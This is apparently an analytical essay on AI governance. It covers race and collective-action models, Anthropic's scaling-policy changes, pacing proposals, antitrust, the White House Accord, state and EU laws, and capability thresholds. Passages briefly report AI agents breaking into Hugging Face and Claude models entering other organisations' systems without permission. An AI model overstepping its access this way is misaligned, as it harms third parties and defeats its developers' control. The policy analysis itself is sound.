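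Some downstream defences work before any harm occurs. For example, a supplier of synthetic DNA can check its customers before an epidemic starts, without help from an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore weakens the claim that the duty belongs to developers more than it weakens the claim that the duty should come early.

The main reply is that some harms spread faster than defences can respond. Suppose an engineered virus infects 50 people and the number of infections doubles every week. After 100 days, about a million people have had it. That is governments' target time for producing a vaccine against a new disease, and it is far faster than they managed with COVID-19. Resilience would still save many lives in the following months. But a safeguard that stopped the attacker from making the virus would also protect the first million people, and hospitals cannot provide that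 safeguard.

Slow adoption also does not protect against a model that does harm while still inside the company that built it. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without any product launch, customer or regulator in between. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure, calling for the ordinary remedies of better isolation and monitoring. They may be right, but only the developer could have applied those remedies on its own computers before the attack.

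Placing the duty on developers also affects who pays for protection. After the incident, OpenAI and other technology leaders published a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. According to Lotz, LASST argues in its suit that OpenAI was pushing the costs of its own unsafe decisions onto everyone else. A precaution taken by a few developers can cost less than the same protection at millions of businesses, many of which have no security staff. Where open models already offer the same ability, businesses need the protection whatever those developers do.

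The two sides are closer on policy than their forecasts suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with forecasters who expect AI to overtake people within years. Both groups agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are worthwhile, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company. Those measures place duties on developers before a catastrophe, though much lighter ones than a licence or a ban. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much further to go, and the answer depends on the harm. Email providers and banks can stop much of the phishing that AI makes easier. Preventing an engineered epidemic requires work by both DNA suppliers and developers, while a company has to provide the first defence against an AI escaping its own test environment.

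## Why one company's precautions may not be enough

A company cannot control how well its rivals isolate their test environments, however well it isolates its own. The fifth premise, that the duties must bind every developer, rests on a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if the whole group acted, but no one gains by acting alone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers are each considering three months of extra safety work, which would prevent $20 billion of expected harm from each developer's AI. Each developer bears 2 percent of any harm, whoever causes it, because a disaster would also hurt its staff, investors and reputation. A developer that does the work alone loses $5 billion in sales to its rivals and saves itself $400 million. If all five do it, customers can't switch to a rival that skipped the work, so each developer loses only $1 billion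 and saves $2 billion, its share of the $100 billion in prevented harm.

All five developers should therefore want a rule that binds them all, even though none has a commercial reason to go first. The rule also needs enforcement, because a developer that broke it while the other four kept it would save $1.6 billion, lose nothing and win customers.

### How the risks add up

If n developers each have the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

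1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them avoid it. With five developers at 1 percent each, the total is 4.9 percent. If one of them stops work altogether, the total is still 3.9 percent.

The least careful developer can add more risk than all the others combined. If four developers each pose a 0.1 percent risk and a fifth poses a 5 percent risk, the total is about 5.4 percent, which is worse than if all five posed a 1 percent risk. Eliminating the risk from the four careful developers would lower the total only to 5 percent, while cutting the fifth developer's risk to 1 percent would lower it to about 1.4 percent. A pledge signed by only the four careful companies could therefore leave nearly all of the risk in place.

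The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful. Developers use similar training methods, so the same flaw could appear in all their models. In the extreme case, where either all five cause a catastrophe or none does, the total risk is only 1 percent, and one company's withdrawal doesn't change it. A company that withdraws could also make the others more dangerous if they hurry to win its former customers. If the risk at each of the remaining four rose from 1 to 1.25 percent, the formula would again give a total of 4.9 percent.

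Acting alone can still be worthwhile. If one of five developers cuts its risk of causing a catastrophe from 1 to 0.1 percent and the others stay at 1 percent, the total risk falls from 4.9 to 4.0 percent. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, this reduction saves more than 8,000 lives in expectation, though most of the risk remains.

### Races and cooperation

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build AI between teams that understand the risk and take it anyway. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity, or how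 much a team minds losing. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worth it whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

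s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces it to 60 percent, and if e is 0.2 or less, the leader can afford to be perfectly safe. Adding more teams tends to narrow the gap between the best two, which makes the race more dangerous.

Information also makes the race more dangerous. Suppose e is 1 and each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1. If two teams know nothing about either team's skill, the model gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. If they know both teams' skills, the average chance rises to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is close behind has more reason to take risks.

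These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that one winner takes everything and that safety always slows a team down, but real AI companies sell competing products side by side, and some customers prefer the safer one. The model is more useful for identifying which factors matter, namely the size of the lead and how much competitors fear each other's success.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield considered when developers would cooperate instead, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five conditions that make it more likely:

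- Each developer trusts the others to cooperate.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- A developer loses little by being careful alone.
- A developer gains little by exploiting its rivals' caution.
- All of them suffer badly if nobody is careful.

Suppose a developer's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 4 if neither is, 2 if only the developer is careful, and 12 if only the rival is. The developer then does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. But if customers start to avoid the less careful company, the 12 might fall to 8. The developer then does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. If government contracts also reward caution, raising the 2 to 3, that threshold falls to one third. An industry can therefore sometimes overcome the incentive to be careless without a law, provided that companies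 have some evidence of what their rivals are doing.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's earlier scaling policies committed it to keeping the total risk from its systems, after safeguards, at an acceptable level, and to pausing if it couldn't. Anthropic replaced that approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

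The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most clearly on AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing it won't make anyone, including teams backed by powerful states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protection against state-level attackers. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level itself, but it does promise ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, and risk reports that outsiders review.

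Some of its promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
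| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic told investors in November it had met. The table omits what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one can't show that its models are safe. In the race model, companies are also most tempted to cut corners when the lead is narrow. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in the situation the table omits, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause even where its commitments don't require one.

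#### Arguments over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal blog post. He saw no plausible way to achieve the security that the old policy seemed to require in time without a pause that might last years. He also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because a conclusion by staff that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to enormous costs for the company. He argued that some competitors would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. He added that a company near the lead is more credible when it proposes a truce than one that has fallen behind.

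Critics replied that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as a binding promise, and that people had made career decisions because of it. One argued that a developer is no longer cautious if it moves as fast as an incautious one. Karnofsky conceded that the original policy had given too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, shows that the promise had always had an exception. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if rivals'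 safeguards lagged, but now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably, because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, the new risk reports would reveal more, and they preferred honesty to a promise the company would not keep. They still thought that dropping its commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would weaken their policies without becoming more transparent. They also argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be doing more to promote regulation.

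In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Their criticism is compatible with the collective action argument, since a company can face a real competitive problem and also use it as an excuse.

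### When every company argues from marginal risk

Anthropic's policy allows it to justify a model partly by arguing that the model's marginal risk is small because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. If Anthropic makes this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of its competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

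Every company could argue that its own model adds no risk because competitors offer similar ones, and then none would be restrained. Suppose a group wants help with a biological weapon, five companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and the chance of a successful attack is 5 percent. If one company withdraws its model, the group uses another and the chance stays at 5 percent. Each company can truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero, although the attack would be impossible if all five withdrew their models. The marginal risks add up to zero instead of 5 percent because each company assumes that the other four will keep offering theirs.

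The objection succeeds for this kind of misuse but is weaker for harms in which one company's model can't substitute for another's. If each developer independently has a 1 percent chance of losing control of its own AI, a fifth developer raises the chance that at least one of them does so from 3.9 to 4.9 percent, so its marginal risk is almost 1 percent. If all five assessed their marginal risk honestly, they would all have to hold back. A company could avoid that conclusion only by showing that its presence makes the others safer, for instance because they adopt its research.

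The argument that a rival would release a dangerous ability anyway also depends on timing. The first company to release it can only claim that a rival might soon do the same. If the rival would have taken six more months, the first company has added six months of danger. And if both companies release early because each expects the other to, their predictions are partly self-fulfilling.

Williams and Freund note that a company that can excuse itself by pointing to rivals has an incentive to claim that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot. Anthropic's disclosure rules make such a claim easier to challenge, but the company's own leaders and trustees still decide whether to accept it. A limit on absolute risk that applied to every developer would remove the excuse. If four of the five companies in the weapon example fixed their safeguards, the fifth would be responsible for the whole 5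 percent.

### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, citing the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can teach researchers far more, he argued, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

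1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

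Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Evaluators need not delay a product, so a company risks little by admitting them before its rivals do. Evaluators could also give rivals the evidence they need to trust one another in the second step. Policymakers were less united than the companies, and White describes their reactions as mixed in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

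Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors), and pacing the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law.

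The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. We would expect this difference from the collective action argument, since a company can more easily accept a longer wait if its rivals must wait too.

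Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Here job candidates, like the customers in the earlier example, avoid the less careful company. But Amodei admits that a leading company also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate.

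### The six-week delay

The sequel also contained a concession by Anthropic, which had delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Parekh said the delay affects pretraining, the first and largest stage, and will last at least six weeks, until January. Smaller-scale research continues.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled how long a delay by Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate was two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the delay's length. Competition makes such a small effect plausible. If a rival is one week behind Anthropic, a six-week delay postpones them by only one week, and if a rival is already ahead, it doesn't postpone them at all.

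However, Anthropic also said it would use the six-week delay to improve security and alignment, which could make its next model less dangerous even if the rest of the industry reached the same abilities at almost the same time. The delay also seems to have done the company little commercial harm. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is far shorter than the possibly years-long pause that worried Karnofsky, but the reaction suggests that companies can afford at least some caution on their own.

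### Antitrust law

If one company's delay achieves so little, several could slow down together, but agreeing to do so could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could harm customers much as an agreement to raise prices does.

On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes this as a potential harm to paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails and rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and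 the response to it as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

In antitrust cases about coordination between companies, American courts generally require proof of an agreement, so a company that slows down by itself faces less legal risk, even if a rival later decides to do the same. But companies that can't discuss their plans find it harder to build the trust they need to cooperate. Congress could grant an antitrust exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would let AI companies share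 information about threats. An exemption that narrow would probably not cover an agreement about how fast to develop AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) opposes the companies' request for an exemption and calls it "a ruse".

Antitrust law is a much bigger obstacle to a joint pledge than to legislation. Companies do not make an agreement with each other by obeying the same statute, and American courts generally protect competitors that lobby together for a new law.

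### Competition with China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so opponents of a slowdown can make the same argument about countries that Anthropic made about its rivals, which is that if the more careful one stops, a less careful one will lead development. Accepting this argument for companies but rejecting it for countries would be inconsistent without explaining how the two cases differ.

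One possible difference is the size of the lead. Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, which American export controls help protect. Amodei and Mowshowitz believe the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This fits the race model, in which a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. But the model also includes enmity. Export controls may widen the lead but also convince China's government that the United States intends to win at its expense, which could cancel some of the benefit of a larger lead.

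Other writers doubt that the race is as fierce as companies suggest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the technology industry has promoted the idea to advance its own agenda, including lighter regulation. A government that believes it is in a desperate race may act accordingly, whatever its rival intends. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development as one way to make cooperation easier.

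Proposals differ on where to begin. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good start, even though the group's ambitious plan puts international coordination first. The Toda Peace Institute considers a coalition of democracies too narrow for risks this large and wants an international body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available. Governments have so far done much less. The most concrete step Amodei mentions is an American move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

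### Verification

Any of these agreements would need a way to catch cheating. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence about them, and it expects that it often won't have enough information. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their proposal because the United States and China do not trust each other.

A very large training run is much easier to check than work on a more efficient training method, because it needs a data centre full of specialised chips, which is hard to hide. Inventing such a method may need only a small team and a modest number of chips. Anthropic's delay shows the difficulty, since a company can truthfully report that it has postponed its largest training run while its smaller experiments continue.

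Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, could see both kinds of work. They could also confirm that a company had kept its promises without revealing how capable its models were. That would help if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that competitors take more risks when they know exactly how close they are to each other.

The same arrangement would be far harder between rival states, because neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors the same access to its best laboratories that employees have. An international agreement would probably have to start with what outsiders can observe, such as data centres and chip shipments. It could then limit the largest training runs, but it would do little to stop researchers from finding ways to build equally dangerous models with smaller runs.

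## What the commitments require, and whether they match the risk

Frontier developers' current duties are far more modest than a limit on training runs. They come from three joint pledges, a European law and its code of practice, and state laws in California and New York. Members of Congress have also proposed three stronger bills.

Such duties are usually judged by proportionality, which means that the greater the harm a company could cause, the stricter its duties should be. For a disaster that may never happen, the duties should be proportionate to the expected harm. A duty that removes little risk at great expense is also disproportionate.

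A duty's strictness depends partly on enforcement. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year, an inspector has a 20 percent chance of noticing that it is missing, and the fine is $1 million. A company that left the safeguard out would expect to pay $200,000 a year in fines. If it cared only about money, it would leave the safeguard out unless the fine exceeded $250 million. When judging a commitment, it therefore helps to know who checks compliance and what happens after a breach, as well as what risk the drafters cited and what they asked for.

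### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The other commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, ways for outsiders to report flaws, research on social harms, and work on problems such as climate change.

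This left a large gap in protection against catastrophe. A company could test a model, learn that it helped people build weapons, publish the result and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments. Nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking a commitment.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 partly closed the gap. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. As written, this is the strictest promise in the three pledges, because it can require a company to give up a product.

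The commitment's strictness depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself. A company that sets them very high gives up nothing. The text let companies define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or other factors, and nearly all chose capabilities. No outside body could overrule a company's choice of threshold or its judgement that a model was still below the threshold.

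### The White House Accord of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have frontier safety frameworks, did not. The accord's full title refers to "super intelligence", but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that this is President Trump's preferred name for AI.

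The risks it names are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, along with models that hack into systems in unintended ways. The last of these followed a run of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord asks for four layers of protection:

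1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Banks have a similar arrangement, and it is a sensible way to catch carelessness. But the accord does not specify how well the controls must work, or how dangerous a model must be before a company has to hold it back. In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments of two years earlier, though it requires much more checking.

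The signed text had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to some dates in December. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

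A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the commitments. In October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). However, the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can embarrass a company or complain to the president, but it can't fine anyone.

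In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no enforcement mechanism either. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex, and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission sues companies that deceive consumers, so it is the federal agency best placed to act when a company breaks a public promise.

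The courts could still give the accord some legal force. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network explained that judges often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. Once six developers have outside auditors, a developer without one will find it harder to claim it took reasonable care. This helps only after someone has suffered harm and sued, so it has all the weaknesses of liability when the harm is very large.

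### The laws in force

The European Union has the strongest law. Developers must comply with the AI Act, and they can show that they do by signing the Code of Practice or in some other way. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but remained bound by the Act. Under the code, a developer decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, assesses each model against that limit, and does not go ahead if the risk is too high. It sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, usually brings in outside evaluators, and reports serious incidents.

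The Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million, which is enough to change the calculation about the missing safeguard. The Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw a model from the European market. But developers still propose their own limits on risk, so the strictness of the rules depends heavily on whether the AI Office is willing to reject limits that allow too much risk.

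California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. It does not require an outside audit, set a standard that a model must meet, or let officials block a release.

A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine would be less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and bad publicity might harm a company more than the fines.

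A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises, but not for making weak ones, gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for legal compliance alongside their better-known policies. This may be ordinary legal caution, but it could leave the state unable to enforce their more ambitious promises.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not include that ban.

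| Instrument | Risk its drafters cited | Main duty | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, social harms | Test models and share information | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks, as each company defines them | Set thresholds and stop if the risk can't stay below them | The company | Bad publicity |
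| EU AI Act and its code | Systemic risk | Assess each model and hold it back if the risk is unacceptable | The AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | Fines of up to 3 percent of revenue, or withdrawal of the model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | State officials, mostly from the company's reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeated ones in New York |
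| White House Accord, 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor that the company hires | Bad publicity |

These drafters had broadly similar worst-case harms in mind, but the penalties range from nothing to hundreds of millions of euros. Politics explains the differences better than proportionality to the risk, which would have led to about the same penalty everywhere. The pledges contain what companies would agree to, and opponents of the state laws negotiated parts of them away.

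### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, three bills on frontier AI were before Congress, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July. According to Capitol Releases, it would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, explains that the bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce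 suspend a model, even one its developer used only internally. In return, states would have lost the power to pass new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to that trade and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. The bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

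Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service's copy of his press release. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It is currently the only bipartisan bill of the three, with one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and two Democrats. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties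 for violations.

SAFE is also the first of these bills to address the speed of development. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs to its research, and could require the company to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the regulator could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. No other duty in the pledges, laws or bills directly addresses the danger that the employees described in *Pacing the Frontier*.

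The bill's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it used to, those 18 months would bring as much progress there as three years once did. The emergency power covers part of the gap if officials learn of a danger in time to use it, but they would have to do so before most of the bill's testing system existed.

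### Capability thresholds in place of risk thresholds

Any rule that tells a company when to stop needs a threshold, which can be based on risk or capability. A risk threshold might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. A capability threshold might be that a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Nearly all company frameworks use capability thresholds, in if-then rules that require certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability.

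Companies have good reasons to base their commitments on capabilities rather than numerical risk limits. They can test a capability before release, and two laboratories that run the same test should get similar results. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an epidemic this way. Forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak differ so widely that a company required to stay below a numerical limit could pick a convenient estimate.

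The same capability can carry very different amounts of risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with a biological attack, and each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success if nothing stopped them. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is then about 10 percent. The model crosses the developer's capability threshold, so the developer fully complies with its policy by adding safeguards. These defeat 99 percent of the attempts, which cuts the yearly chance to about 0.1 percent.

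A developer that had promised to keep the chance below 0.01 percent would still be ten times over its limit and would have to hold the model back. If the model then becomes cheaper and ten times as many people try, the yearly chance rises to about 1 percent. The model has no new capabilities, so the increase would not trigger any capability threshold.

Companies could compensate by monitoring changes outside their laboratories, such as how many attackers there are and what equipment those attackers can buy, but few promise to. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the 12 companies they evaluated a score of 10 percent or lower for monitoring such changes. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 percent.

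Capability thresholds also make it harder to notice when a company lowers its standards. If a company raises its accepted risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, anyone can see that it has become ten times more tolerant, but outsiders can disagree about whether replacing "meaningful uplift" with "significant uplift" changes anything.

Even a precise capability threshold doesn't measure harm. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is one of the few with numbers. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. This is clear enough to test, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe becomes at that speed, or why the fraction should be a fifth rather than a third.

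The two approaches can work together. A company could state how much risk it accepts, use a risk model to work out which capabilities would exceed it, and add a margin of safety in case the model is wrong. The capability test would still trigger the safeguards day to day, but critics could check the reasoning behind it. Stelling and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, and they found the companies weakest in this area.

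### How the company frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, scored every company on 65 criteria, from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent. One researcher made a first assessment, others checked the scores for consistency, and the group published its reasoning for all 780 scores. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

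| Area | Median company | Best company | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 percent | 32 percent (OpenAI) | 47 percent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 percent | 28 percent (OpenAI) | 39 percent |
| Reducing risks | 21 percent | 41 percent (Anthropic) | 54 percent |
| Governance | 20 percent | 49 percent (Anthropic) | 75 percent |
| Overall | 18 percent | 34 percent (Anthropic) | 54 percent |

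No company expressed its tolerance for risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI puts rough numbers on severe harm but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI's framework mentions more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse but has no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and gives them no criteria for acceptable risk.

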